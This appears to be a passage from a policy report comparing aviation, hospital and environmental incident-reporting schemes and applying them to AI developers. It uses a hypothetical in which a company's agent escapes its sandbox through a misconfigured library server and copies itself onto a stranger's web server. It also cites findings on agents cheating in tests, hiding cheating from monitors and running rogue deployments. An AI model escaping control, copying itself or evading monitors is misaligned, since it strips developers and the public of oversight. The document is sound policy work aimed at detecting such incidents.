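2. Two analysts read it within five working days. The analysts are experienced pilots, controllers and mechanics. If the report describes a hazard that somebody should fix, they can send out an alert that leaves out identifying details.
3. Analysts combine reports about the same event and choose some for closer study. They may phone the reporter with questions.
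4. NASA returns the strip to the reporter as proof of filing, removes all identifying data and destroys the original report.
5. The reports that analysts have studied closely go into a public database without names.

NASA needs the reporter's name for a short time so that an analyst can call the reporter. A fully anonymous tip would offer better protection, but the analyst couldn't ask what an ambiguous sentence meant.

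### The waiver of penalties

The FAA also promises not to fine some of the people who report, or suspend their licences, even if it finds that they broke a rule. The promise applies if:

- the violation was inadvertent;
- it did not involve a crime, an accident or evidence that the person is unqualified;
- the FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years;
- the person can prove that they sent NASA a report within ten days of the violation, or of when they knew or should have known about it.

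This works better for a pilot than the reduced penalties in Kaplow and Shavell's model, where people report themselves to the authority that punishes them. A pilot who files with NASA tells the FAA nothing. If the FAA learns of the violation some other way, the pilot shows the strip and avoids the penalty. Filing requires little more than time, so it is worthwhile even if the FAA will probably never find out about the violation.

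An AI engineer could not easily get the same deal. The FAA controls a penalty that pilots fear, but no regulator licenses AI engineers, who are more likely to fear dismissal. An engineer would have to rely on confidentiality, which would also be weaker than it is for pilots. A pilot who reports to NASA is one of a great many, but only a few companies train frontier models. If a published alert described a sandbox escape through a server for software libraries, Aldermoor's managers would recognise the incident and know which four engineers had read the log.

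### What the reports reveal

NASA has sent more than 8,150 alerts to organisations that can fix problems, or about one for every 280 reports. In February 2026 it sent 36, including 13 about airport facilities or procedures. Most alerts concern small problems. After a 2023 alert about confusing taxiway markings at Los Angeles airport, the airport said it would enlarge a painted X and move it closer to the runway edge, so that pilots would not mistake a closed area for part of the taxiway. Another alert that year concerned two charts that gave different directions for aircraft to circle while waiting near a radio beacon. The FAA confirmed the discrepancy and gave a date for correcting the charts.

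Over time, small reports can add up to a larger change. NASA says the system contributed considerably to the 1981 "sterile cockpit" rule, which bars crews from non-essential activities during critical parts of a flight, and helped give rise to the collision-avoidance equipment that airliners carry. NASA was celebrating its own programme's anniversary, so it may have overstated the system's role. It also concedes that nobody can know how many accidents the reports have prevented.

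Researchers can search the public database, and a monthly newsletter prints excerpts for pilots and others to learn from. If the system had existed in 1974, an analyst could have warned every airline about the approach to Dulles within days of the first crew's near miss.

### Why the counts are not rates

NASA received 107,879 reports in 2019 and 65,656 in 2020, a fall of 39%. The pandemic had grounded much of the world's air traffic, so the fall does not mean that each flight had become safer. Reports have grown 25-fold from 400 a month because more people fly, more of them know about the system, and they can now file online. This growth does not mean that flying has become 25 times as dangerous.

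Dividing by the number of flights would not solve the problem, because people choose whether to report. Suppose pilots take 100 wrong turns a year at one airport and 50 at another with the same traffic. If they report 20% of the wrong turns at the first and 60% at the second, NASA receives 20 reports about the first and 30 about the second, which makes the safer airport look worse.

The waiver also distorts the numbers, since people have an extra reason to report mistakes that might lead to a penalty. Analysts then select what goes into the public database, which distorts the numbers further. One report is enough to get a chart corrected, but a regulator that wants to know how common a hazard is needs a source that does not depend on anyone's decision to report, such as radar records.

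### What hospital records show about reporting

Medicine offers a better test of reporting, because doctors can count the harm by reading patients' records. The inspector general's office at the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) did this for 780 patients who were in hospital in October 2008 and covered by Medicare, the federal insurance scheme mainly for older people. The doctors found that care had harmed 27% of the patients, about half of them only temporarily.

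The office then asked the hospitals whether their internal reporting systems had recorded the same events. HHS OIG's *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm* reports that the systems had recorded 14% of them. Staff had not considered another 61% reportable, and the remaining 25% were of kinds that staff commonly reported but had not reported this time. According to HealthExec's *OIG*, staff had reported only two of the 18 events that caused permanent disability or death.

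About half the US states also ran reporting systems for hospitals, most of which required reports of particular kinds of harm. HHS OIG's *Few Adverse Events in Hospitals Were Reported* (2012) examined 293 events and found that state rules required hospitals to report 35 of them. Hospitals had reported three of the 35, and six of the 32 unreported events had contributed to a patient's death.

Deliberate concealment does not seem to explain this. For 31 of the 32 missing reports, the hospital had no internal record of the event either, and HHS OIG concluded that hospitals were mostly failing to identify events. Yet some of these patients had needed life-saving treatment, so staff must have noticed that something was wrong. They had treated it as a medical problem to solve rather than an event to report. An AI engineer who stops a runaway agent and repairs the server might likewise not think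 of the incident as something to report.

HHS OIG repeated the exercise with patients discharged in October 2018.

| | October 2008 | October 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| **Patients harmed by their care** | 27% | 25% |
| **Harm events that hospitals had recorded** | 14% | 35%, with another 16% unclear |
| **Recorded events that hospitals had to report, and did** | 3 of 4 | 5 of 15 |

The second row suggests that hospitals had become better at noticing harm, but the later study also included surveillance systems other than incident reports. The unclear 16% comes from Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that hospitals investigated few of the events they recorded, and that even fewer led to safer care.

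The last row weakens the conclusion that hospitals report what they know about. In 2018 they failed to report ten reportable events they knew about, although the later study also covered federal infection rules. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) attributes some of these failures to confusion. In one case, staff did not report an infection because they wrongly believed the patient had arrived with it.

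Hospitals also reported seven of the 79 recorded events that they had no duty to report. This rate of 9%, compared with 33% under a duty, suggests that duties help. But 15 events is a very small sample, and the two groups contain different kinds of events. The 9% also excludes anything hospitals told the confidential bodies that Congress created to receive such reports, because the law protects what they are told. So even this unusually good evidence cannot show whether duties or confidentiality produce more information.

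### The Patient Safety Act

Congress created patient safety organisations in the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. A hospital can contract with one to analyse harm and near misses and advise on preventing them. Regulators and health insurers may not serve as patient safety organisations. The hospital's reports to the organisation are confidential, and with limited exceptions, people who sue the hospital cannot obtain them. The Act does not protect the patient's original medical record.

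HHS OIG's *Patient Safety Organizations*, a survey published in 2019, found that more than half of general hospitals worked with a patient safety organization. Of those, 80% said the feedback had helped them prevent harm. The survey did not measure whether their patients were safer.

The Act was also supposed to help hospitals across the country learn from one another, but it has been much less successful at this. Patient safety organisations may send reports to a national set of databases, but they are not required to. According to HHS OIG's *The Patient Safety Organization Program* (2025), only three of the 44 that worked with hospitals sent anything in 2022. The databases received about 200,000 reports that year, while a single organisation told the inspectors that it collects 500,000 a year. Organisations also define harm differently, which makes their data hard to combine.

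The crash of TWA Flight 514 showed the danger of a warning that stays inside one company. A hospital's report of a near miss may now go no further than the patient safety organisation that the hospital pays for advice. The National Academies' *Peer Review of a Report on Strategies to Improve Patient Safety* (2021) found it unclear whether these organisations were mainly advising each hospital on its own data or combining lessons from many hospitals.

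Hospitals also doubt that what they report will stay confidential. Some fear that the health department will punish them for events in the national databases, although a contractor removes identifying details and the department's agencies cannot see the originals. State courts have disagreed about what the law protects, and some state inspectors have asked for protected material. While reports to NASA go to one recipient under one set of rules, a hospital has to consider how a judge in its own state might rule years later.

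The overall rate of harm barely changed between 2008 and 2018. Harm might have increased without the Act, so this does not prove that the Act failed. HHS OIG notes that there is little research on whether the programme has improved safety nationally, and the 2018 study did not compare hospitals that took part with those that did not.

### What AI developers have shared in confidence

METR ran a confidential assessment of AI developers in early 2026, several months before it investigated the Hugging Face breach. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examines the risk that AI agents used inside a developer might act against the developer's intentions. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part. They let METR test their most capable internal models and read the models' raw reasoning, and each company gave METR non-public information about how it used and monitored AI.

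METR then wrote a private report for each company. According to Backlist's *METR’s first Frontier Risk Report*, which carries METR's own summary, the companies could decide which non-public evidence appeared in the public report but had no editorial control over the report. METR had less freedom in its 2025 report on GPT-5, whose text OpenAI's staff had to approve.

The assessment reached a conclusion unfavourable to the developers. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge. METR also judged that the agents were far from able to keep one running against a determined effort to shut it down.

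Confidential access produced far less information about individual incidents. METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents acted clearly against a user's intentions. METR found 18 in its own tests and 24 in public documents, and the companies shared the other two anonymously.

Two incidents is very few for four large developers. METR had found more than 100 cheating solutions in its own tests and published only the most interesting, so incidents of some kind were not rare. The companies may have told METR about other incidents that it could not publish, or their staff may not have recognised some events as incidents, as happened in the hospitals. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies failed to catch or chose not to report.

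The collection has the same weakness as NASA's counts. Of the 24 public cases, 21 came from Anthropic's system cards and three from an OpenAI blog post. Anthropic published more detail, so these numbers don't show that its agents misbehave seven times as often as OpenAI's, or that Google's and Meta's never do.

### Sharing between competitors

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs a channel for developers to tell one another about dangers. According to the Future of Life Institute, the Forum's members, including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, have signed an agreement to share information about threats, vulnerabilities and advances in capability. The agreement covers only risks to national security and public safety, such as help with biological weapons or advanced cyberattacks.

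This addresses the failure that preceded TWA 514, at least among members. If one developer found that its agents could escape through a common type of server, the others could check their own servers. But the volunteers who ran the German wiki were not members, and the agreement might not cover an agent that hides its cheating from a monitor. There seems to be no public count of what members have shared, so outsiders cannot tell how much they use the channel, if at all.

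Competitors can also review each other's safety, as well as exchange warnings. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, US nuclear operators set up the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which sends experienced staff from other plants to review each plant and gives the findings to its managers in confidence. Operators had a strong reason to accept this, since a serious accident at one plant could turn the public against all of them. It is hard to say how much the reviews improved safety, because the findings are secret and a federal regulator inspects the same plants. An accident at one AI developer could also harm its rivals to some extent, but AI developers compete much more directly than nuclear operators do, and an engineer who reviewed a rival's unreleased model would learn things very valuable to their own employer.

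### The undisclosed US testing framework

The US government has its own confidential arrangement. In June 2026 President Trump signed an executive order asking developers to give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release. The White House finished a framework for these voluntary tests by the start of August. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that the White House would not disclose the framework's contents, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

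CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that neither the government nor the companies have to publish results or say whether a company took part. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had submitted Astra, its most powerful model at the time, and called the process "productive". Outsiders cannot tell what the government tested, what it found or whether OpenAI changed anything as a result.

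There are sensible reasons to withhold test questions and some results, but they do not explain why the public cannot know the general rules. A column in Semafor argues that the tests give the government a potentially valuable strategic head start on new hacking abilities, which it would want to keep private anyway. A developer that knew the exact test questions could also train its model to pass them. NASA keeps the names of people who file reports secret but publishes its rules in full, so a pilot knows what protection a report will bring.

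The secrecy also affects companies unequally. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, reports that the largest companies have read the framework, while open-source developers were largely left out of the preview. A coalition from the political left and right wants the government to publish the framework.

| | Who supplies the information | What outsiders can see | Who can act on it |
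|---|---|---|---|
| **Aviation Safety Reporting System** | Individual aviation workers | The rules, the counts and selected reports without names | The FAA, airports and others who receive alerts |
| **Patient safety organisations** | Hospitals and other providers | National summaries from the few organisations that contribute | Mostly the hospital itself |
| **METR's assessment** | Four developers | The participants' names, METR's conclusions and the evidence companies approved | The developer |
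| **Frontier Model Forum** | Member companies | The general scope of the agreement | Members |
| **US testing framework** | Developers that volunteer | Whatever the government or a developer announces | Unclear |

### Checking a channel from outside

If a channel hides both the reports and their sources, outsiders cannot easily tell whether it receives important information or almost none. The hospital studies suggest a way to find out. An auditor could take a random sample of a developer's agent runs, read the logs closely, count the unauthorised actions and check how many of them anyone had reported to the channel. If a sample of 2,000 runs contained 40 unauthorised actions and the channel had received reports of six, the channel would be capturing 15% of them. Publishing that figure would not identify anyone who had reported.

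The method needs good logs, an auditor who can recognise unauthorised actions, and a law that lets the auditor see the reports the channel has received. The Patient Safety Act's protection kept confidential reports out of HHS OIG's count, so a law on AI would do better to allow auditors this access from the start.

### A recipient that cannot act

NASA acknowledges that its reporting system has no direct authority to correct safety problems. If an airport ignores an alert, NASA cannot force it to fix the problem. To some extent, getting reports depends on this limit, since people confide in NASA because it cannot punish them. The arrangement works because others do have power. The FAA reads the alerts, and an airport that ignored one would have to justify its inaction if an accident followed.

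An AI channel would work best for hazards that several developers share, such as a misconfigured server, because a warning without names could lead all of them to check. It would help much less with a danger specific to one model, which the developer may be the only one able to fix. If the developer already knows and has decided not to fix it, an engineer needs to tell a body that can intervene, because one without authority can't make the developer act.

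A confidential body could pass on reports of imminent danger, as long as it told reporters about the exception in advance. The exception would make reporters somewhat less candid. But the aviation waiver excludes accidents and crimes, and pilots still send thousands of reports a month, so a narrow exception need not make a channel useless.

A recipient may also be too weak to use the information it receives. The US testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, has an annual budget of $10 million, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* reports that the centre has no permanent leader and has stopped publishing its research. Two former officials told AP that officials at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials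 to move to White House* describes a reported plan to move three senior officials from the centre to the White House.

Some people told AP that moving the centre closer to the president might bring it more money and influence. The move would also make the centre less like NASA, which is useful to pilots because it is separate from the FAA. A developer might hesitate to describe a failed safeguard to officials whose colleagues set policy for its industry. If the developer was on good terms with the White House, the public might instead worry that officials would withhold bad news.

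### Taking credit for secret disclosures

A developer can tell the public that it shares safety information with experts, while confidentiality hides how little it shared. No airline can do this with the aviation system, because individuals file the reports and NASA deletes their names. METR names its four participants but not the source of the two anonymous incidents, so a company that shared no incidents gets the same public credit as one that did.

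If METR published the number of incidents each company shared, the most candid company would look the most dangerous. It might be better for METR to ask every company the same questions and publish which ones each company refused to answer, but not the findings.

Government tests raise a similar problem, because a company need not say whether it took part. It can announce a review that went well and keep quiet about one that went badly. The government could require any company that publicly mentions a confidential review to let the reviewers correct a misleading description of it. An honest developer would lose little by agreeing. The rule would be less effective against vague descriptions such as "productive", which are hard to prove false.

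Secrecy can also keep information from the people who were harmed. Staff at one patient safety group told HHS OIG that hospitals may report an event to a patient safety organisation solely to stop patients and families from learning about it. HHS OIG did not establish whether this happens. The Act limits this risk by protecting the hospital's report but not the medical record, and an AI law could likewise protect an engineer's account but not the underlying log. Aldermoor could then describe the escape in confidence, but the owner of the web server could still demand the log in a lawsuit.

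## Designs that combine duties with confidentiality

A confidential channel can attract candid reports but cannot make anyone act on them, whereas a reporting duty gives a regulator something to act on but makes people more guarded. European aviation has combined the two since 2015, and the US Environmental Protection Agency has for three decades offered lower fines to companies that report their own violations. These examples offer lessons for AI law, but neither shows that a combined scheme would work for AI.

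### The working parts

A combined scheme requires reports of a few easily recognised events and leaves everything else to a voluntary channel. Several other rules affect what people risk by using either route.

| Part | What it repairs | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| **Narrow duty to report observable events** | A developer may not keep quiet about an escape that its logs plainly show | Developers have a reason to keep poorer logs |
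| **Voluntary channel for everything else** | Staff have somewhere to take suspicions and weak safeguards | The number of reports reveals little about how common a problem is |
| **Separate body to receive voluntary reports** | People need not confess to the office that punishes them | The body cannot order repairs, and the government must fund it |
| **Use limits** | A report does not become evidence against the person who made it | The regulator must drop some cases it could have won |
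| **Leniency** | A company loses less by owning up | Companies may come to see it as a discount on misconduct |
| **Exceptions for imminent danger and deliberate wrongdoing** | The scheme does not shelter saboteurs or leave the public exposed | Reporters must guess whether an exception will apply to them |

A use limit restricts the evidence a regulator can use, so a developer may still pay the full fine if the regulator proves its case with other evidence. Leniency, which is easy to confuse with a use limit, allows the regulator to rely on the developer's own confession but reduces the fine.

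The reporting duty should be narrow because a penalty for silence is fair only if people can tell when they must report. A duty to report unauthorised use of outside computers would meet that test. It is much harder to say when an engineer's vague worry about a model becomes something the law requires them to report.

### European aviation's two tracks

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 376/2014* requires certain people, including pilots in command, maintenance engineers, air traffic staff and ground handlers, to report occurrences that may pose a significant risk to aviation safety. They have 72 hours after learning of an occurrence to report it, normally to their employer, which then has 72 hours to tell the national authority or the EU's aviation agency. The European Commission publishes a list of reportable occurrences, with a simplified version for less complex aircraft.

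The voluntary track covers events that the compulsory one may miss, reports from people not on the list, and anything else the reporter considers a hazard. Employers must pass on voluntary reports that may reveal a real safety risk, so a manager cannot withhold such a report just because it was voluntary.

Regulation 376/2014 lets each country choose its aviation regulator, its accident investigators or another independent body to receive reports, as long as the people handling them work independently and protect the reporter's identity. A separate recipient like NASA is not required. Using the existing regulator is cheaper than funding a second agency, but a pilot then has to trust the staff who handle reports not to reveal the pilot's identity to the rest of the regulator.

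The main protections are these:

- National databases never record the names or addresses of individuals.
- Authorities and employers may not use the information to attribute blame or liability.
- Governments do not bring proceedings over an inadvertent breach that they know about only because somebody reported it, unless national criminal law provides otherwise.
- In disciplinary or administrative proceedings, nobody may use a report against the person who made it or anyone it mentions.
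- Employers may not penalise staff because of what a report contains.

The last three protections cover ordinary carelessness but not wilful misconduct. They also exclude "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" by someone who badly fails in their professional duty and causes foreseeable damage or seriously compromises safety. Authorities can still take any action that safety requires, such as grounding a faulty aircraft after reading a report about it.

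Protecting the people mentioned in a report partly answers the objection that personal reporting duties will stop colleagues from confiding in one another. A mechanic who admits a mistake to a colleague has less to fear if the colleague's report cannot count against either of them. According to the recitals, which explain the law's purpose, someone who had a duty to report the same event and intentionally kept silent should lose this protection. The mechanic therefore has a reason to report before the colleague does.

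Most of these protections cover individuals. The law defines a reporter as a natural person, and its recitals leave third parties' civil claims to national law. An AI law copied from it would protect Aldermoor's engineers more clearly than Aldermoor itself, although the company has the most to lose from a report. Lawmakers would have to add leniency for companies to make Aldermoor more willing to report.

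It is hard to say how much extra information the scheme has produced. EU Monitor's *Annexes to COM(2020)733* (2020), which reproduces part of the Commission's review, records that the Commission and member states had fully implemented the rules on access to the central database. This is evidence that the database is in use but does not show that pilots report more than they would without the law.

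### What prompts companies to report themselves

The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) introduced its Audit Policy in 1995. A fine for breaking environmental law has two components. One recovers the money a company saved by breaking the law, and the other, which the agency calls the gravity component, is an added punishment. The revised policy (EPA, 2000) waives the whole gravity component for a company that meets nine conditions.

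According to FedCenter, the company must find the violation through its own systematic checks, outside any monitoring the law requires. It must tell the agency within 21 days and generally fix the problem within 60 days. Repeat violations and those that cause serious harm do not qualify. A company that meets every condition except systematic checking gets a 75% reduction in the gravity component of the penalty.

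Short and Toffel's *Turning Themselves In* examines which facilities used the policy. Facilities were more likely to report themselves if officials had recently inspected them or taken enforcement action against them, or if the EPA had picked them out for closer scrutiny. Larger facilities also reported more. The study found some evidence that US state laws granting immunity to companies that reported themselves increased self-reporting, but no evidence that state laws keeping audit documents out of court did.

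These findings suggest that companies report themselves mainly when they expect to get caught, and that a lower penalty helps a little. Inspectors may have chosen facilities that had more to report, which would exaggerate the effect of inspections. Even so, the findings are a reason to doubt that leniency would prompt much self-reporting under US state AI laws. None of these laws clearly lets a regulator send in inspectors, so developers would face little of the pressure that seems to have led companies to report to the EPA.

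### Mostly paperwork

In *Big Field, Small Potatoes*, Pfaff and Sanchirico (2004) compared about 3,400 violations that companies disclosed under the Audit Policy between 1994 and 1999 with those the EPA found by its usual methods.

| | Disclosed under the Audit Policy | Found by standard enforcement |
|---|---|---|
| **Share that concerned reporting or record-keeping** | 91.5% | 17.0% |
| **Average fine per violation, before any leniency** | $5,674 | $17,800 in the agency's own proceedings; $527,236 in court |

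In one case, the telephone company GTE disclosed that it had failed to notify authorities about batteries containing sulphuric acid at 229 sites, which the EPA counted as 511 violations. Disclosures of actual pollution were rare. Fines are missing for about half of the standard cases, so those averages are rough, but the difference in the type of violation is too large for missing data to explain.

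The policy's exclusion of serious harm does not seem to explain much of this. EHS Daily Advisor quotes the EPA as saying that nearly 28,000 facilities made disclosures between 1995 and 2020, and that the agency refused leniency because of serious harm or imminent danger fewer than a dozen times. But some companies with serious violations may not have applied because they knew they would not qualify.

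Pfaff and Sanchirico suggest that the structure of the fine may be responsible. Let *F* be the total fine, *x* the share of it that the EPA waives, and *p* the chance that the EPA finds the violation anyway. A company that reports pays *F*(1 − *x*), and one that stays silent expects to pay *pF*. Reporting is cheaper when

*x* > 1 − *p*

which is Kaplow and Shavell's condition for self-reporting with the waiver written into it. The size of the fine cancels out, so raising every fine would not change which violations companies report.

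GTE had saved only $52,264 by not filing its notices, and the waived punishment came to $2.38 million, or 98% of the fine. Reporting was therefore worthwhile if the chance of detection was above about 2%. If a factory saved so much money by not installing a filter that punishment made up only 40% of its fine, it would report only if it thought the chance of detection was above 60%. This kind of leniency works best for the violations that save companies the least money, which in many cases are also the least harmful.

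Other explanations are possible. Companies may have disclosed minor violations to distract the EPA from major ones. A company that admits to pollution is also more likely to face a private lawsuit than one that admits to a missing form, and the EPA cannot waive a private claim. Some companies may have found serious leaks and fixed them without telling anyone, which would help the environment but not appear in the figures.

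For this reason, Pfaff and Sanchirico question whether leniency should depend on disclosure. They suggest the regulator could reduce a fine whenever the company's own investigation helped the regulator find the violation. Under such a rule in AI law, a developer whose detailed logs later helped prove a case against it would pay a smaller fine than one that kept no logs. This would give developers a reason to investigate, but the regulator would have to learn of the problem some other way.

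Minor disclosures can still be informative. *Coming Clean and Cleaning Up* (Toffel and Short, 2008) found that facilities that committed to policing themselves under the policy afterwards had, on average, fewer abnormal releases of toxic pollution and less scrutiny from regulators. Both effects were strong among facilities with clean records, but the paper found no evidence of either among those with worse records. The published version (Toffel and Short, 2011) again found improvements among companies that reported themselves, and concluded that these companies had earned the lighter scrutiny. A disclosure may therefore help a regulator identify careful companies, even if it reveals little about the most dangerous problems.

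### Proposals for AI

Kolt and colleagues propose safe harbours, modelled on environmental and financial regulation, that would protect developers from legal liability for what they report. Experience with the Audit Policy suggests that, under such a safe harbour, a developer might report hundreds of late forms and mislabelled test results but not disclose that it had left out a safeguard to save time.

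A waiver is also worth little if the fine is small, and SB 53's fines are so low that waiving them would offer a large developer almost nothing. The EU AI Act allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for developers of general-purpose models. For a developer with an annual turnover of $10 billion, that is up to $300 million, so a safe harbour in the EU could be a real inducement.

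The Act already contains a limited safe harbour. Companies that join an official test programme and follow the agreed plan and the authority's guidance in good faith do not face fines under the Act, although they remain liable for damage to others. Lawmakers could write a similar clause for incident reports, but they would have to specify whether it covered only the reported failure or also related breaches that the regulator discovered while investigating.

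The EU's Code of Practice has a weaker protection, under which reporting a serious incident is not an admission of wrongdoing. This should help a developer that is unsure whether an event qualifies, because it can file a report without conceding fault. But this rule does not stop the European AI Office, which receives the reports and helps to enforce the Act, from using the facts in them. If a developer describes a failed safeguard, the office could therefore use that description against it.

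Kolt and colleagues also propose differential disclosure, in which different recipients get different parts of the same information. Details of how a developer builds and trains its models would go only to government. Information about risks, harms and safeguards would also go to other developers and independent experts. An incident report could describe what the model did without revealing its design. Developers could restrict the most dangerous findings to particular government agencies.

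Under the same proposal, government would know which developer had sent a report, while rivals and outside experts could receive a version without the developer's name. European aviation has a similar system, in which names of individuals are removed from the databases but regulators can still see which organisation was involved. Companies asking about matters outside their own business normally get only anonymous or combined information.

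Under the proposal, only developers that contribute information would receive it. This discourages free-riding, but a small developer with nothing to report might not learn of a danger that its rivals knew about. An exception for urgent warnings would solve most of that problem.

Differential disclosure reduces the commercial cost of reporting, which neither use limits nor leniency can do. However, some information is hard to classify. Kolt and colleagues note that a technique for aligning a model with human intentions may be both a safeguard and a valuable part of the model's design. Anonymity may also fail, since a rival could recognise a developer from the tests it ran. The database would also be valuable to thieves, and experts consulted for *Beyond Predictable Paths* warned about leaks of incident data and attacks on the reporting system.

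### Buying immunity

The most serious objection to these protections is that a developer could use them to escape punishment. It could break a rule, profit from doing so, and report the violation when discovery seemed likely. Such a report would benefit the developer more than the public.

Suppose a developer saves $4 million by delaying a safeguard. The fine is $10 million, of which $4 million recovers the saving and $6 million is punishment. The chance of detection is 10%, so the expected fine for staying silent is $1 million.

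| | Cost of reporting | What the developer does |
|---|---|---|
| **No leniency** | $10 million | Stays silent |
| **The regulator waives the punishment only** | $4 million | Stays silent |
| **The regulator waives everything** | Nothing | Reports, and keeps the $4 million |

Full immunity leads the violator to report but makes the violation profitable. The EPA's approach keeps the violation unprofitable for anyone who reports it, but no one will report unless the chance of detection rises above 40%. A regulator that wants reports of serious violations without granting full immunity therefore has to inspect more often, and cannot get the same result by rewording the waiver.

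Careful drafting can still prevent the worst abuses. A use limit can protect the report without protecting the facts in it, so the regulator can still prove its case from logs or witnesses. Regulation 376/2014 bars proceedings only where the authorities know about a breach solely because of a report, which could lead to arguments about what the regulator knew and when. An AI regulator could reduce these arguments by keeping a dated record of its open investigations and requiring the developer to preserve its logs as soon as a report arrives. The AI Act requires some companies to keep logs for at least six months, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* points out that this may be too short for a problem that develops slowly.

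Deadlines also limit how far companies can use disclosure to gain immunity. To qualify for the Audit Policy's penalty discount, a company must disclose a violation within 21 days of finding it, and before the government or a private litigant prompts it. A similar rule would discourage AI developers from waiting for an inspection before disclosing. But a developer that missed the deadline would have little reason to report at all, so it might be better to reduce the discount gradually than to end it on a single day.

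The exceptions for repeat violations and deliberate wrongdoing stop a developer from planning to break a rule and then confess, but they also make reporters less sure that they are protected. Aldermoor's lawyers might wonder whether a manager who postponed a repair was careless or broke the rule deliberately, and advise against reporting until they knew. Kolt and colleagues also want penalties for false reports, whether negligent or deliberate. A penalty for deliberate falsehood seems clearly right, but one for negligent mistakes could discourage the quick, incomplete notices that a regulator needs in an emergency.

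A developer might also report to avoid inspections. Stafford (2006), in *Should You Turn Yourself In?*, found that facilities handling hazardous waste were less likely to be inspected after they had reported themselves, and concluded that they might be able to disclose strategically. In her data, facilities with good records may have gained less from reporting than those with poor ones. Toffel and Short found the opposite in their 2008 paper on air pollution, where only facilities with clean records received lighter scrutiny. The two studies covered different laws, so both could be right. An AI regulator could avoid the problem by choosing some inspections at random and announcing that reports would not affect the choice. However, it could not then use those inspections to spend less time on careful developers.

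Finally, a scheme can preserve victims' claims for compensation, as the EU's aviation law does. Otherwise a government would be waiving compensation owed to other people. But reporting then remains costly for developers, most of all for the incidents that outsiders most need to know about.

### Aldermoor under a combined scheme

Suppose Aldermoor had to report, within three days, any time a model used an outside computer system that it was not authorised to use for its task. The agent's visit to the stranger's web server clearly qualifies, so Aldermoor files a short notice with the date, the system the agent reached and confirmation that the run has ended. The regulator tells Aldermoor to preserve its logs and makes sure the server's owner knows about the visit.

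The notice leaves out the fact that the library server had been misconfigured for months, and that a manager had decided not to check it. One of the engineers reports both facts to a separate safety body, which has no power to punish anyone. An analyst there phones the engineer, works out how the agent got through, and warns other developers to check their own library servers. The warning omits names, but Aldermoor's managers may still guess who spoke. The body could make the source harder to guess by waiting for similar reports from other companies, but this would delay the warning.

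Aldermoor's published framework also still contains its false claim about internet access. The company has 21 days from reading the log to admit the mistake, and 60 days to correct the framework and repair the server. If it does both, it avoids a punitive fine and pays back only what it saved by neglecting the server. If it leaves the claim in place after the deadline, the false statement is no longer an innocent mistake, and the exception for deliberate wrongdoing applies.

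The outside evaluator can also use the voluntary channel, provided the law overrides its contract with Aldermoor. If the evaluator reported that the agent had copied itself to the stranger's server and was still running there, the safety body would tell the regulator at once, under an exception it had announced in advance.

Under this scheme, a regulator would learn of the escape within days, and other developers would learn how it happened. But a developer that keeps no log could comply with every rule and still report nothing. A combined scheme therefore also needs the detection duty that LawAI proposes and inspectors who sample the logs.

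### Six designs compared

The table compares six designs on the five measures of yield: how many of the existing facts reach outsiders, how serious those facts are, whether they arrive in time, how much the reports explain, and what the recipient can do with them. Entries marked **E** rest on evidence (a count, survey, experiment or documented case), nearly all of it from other industries. Entries marked **A** rest on argument from incentives or from the text of a law.

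| | Share of facts | Seriousness | Timing | Detail | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Developer duty** | Low where anyone has checked: hospitals reported 3 of 35 events (E) | Depends on the trigger; California's excludes most near misses (A) | Days, once the developer recognises the event (A) | Often thin: car makers gave evasive answers about defects (E) | The regulator can investigate and penalise (A) |
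| **Auditor duty** | Few reports: 29 in about seven years under section 10A (E) | High, since minor matters stay with the company (A) | Late if audits are annual (A) | Good if the auditor can open the records (A) | The regulator can act against the company (A) |
| **Staff duty** | An order raised willingness to report from 33% to 55% in a laboratory (E) | Weaker than money for misconduct that seems minor (E) | Early, unless people miss the deadline and then stay silent (A) | Poorer if colleagues stop confiding in one another (A) | The regulator can investigate and penalise (A) |
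| **Protected staff channel** | Employees exposed 17% of 216 corporate frauds (E) | Mixed, with unfounded claims if protection is automatic (E) | Often late: continuing wrongdoing typically lasted about three years (E) | Good on what managers knew and hid (E) | The regulator can act, if it has staff to read tips (A) |
| **Confidential learning channel** | Many reports, but an unknown share: over 10,000 a month in US aviation (E) | Mostly small hazards (E) | Fast: analysts read US aviation reports within five working days (E) | Good, because analysts can phone the reporter (A) | Warnings to others, with no power to order repairs (E) |
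| **Combined scheme** | Higher than a duty or a voluntary channel alone (A) | The duty brings in serious events (A); leniency brought in mostly paperwork (E) | Days for compulsory reports, less certain for voluntary ones (A) | A short notice, with explanations from staff (A) | Enforcement from independent evidence, and warnings from voluntary reports (A) |
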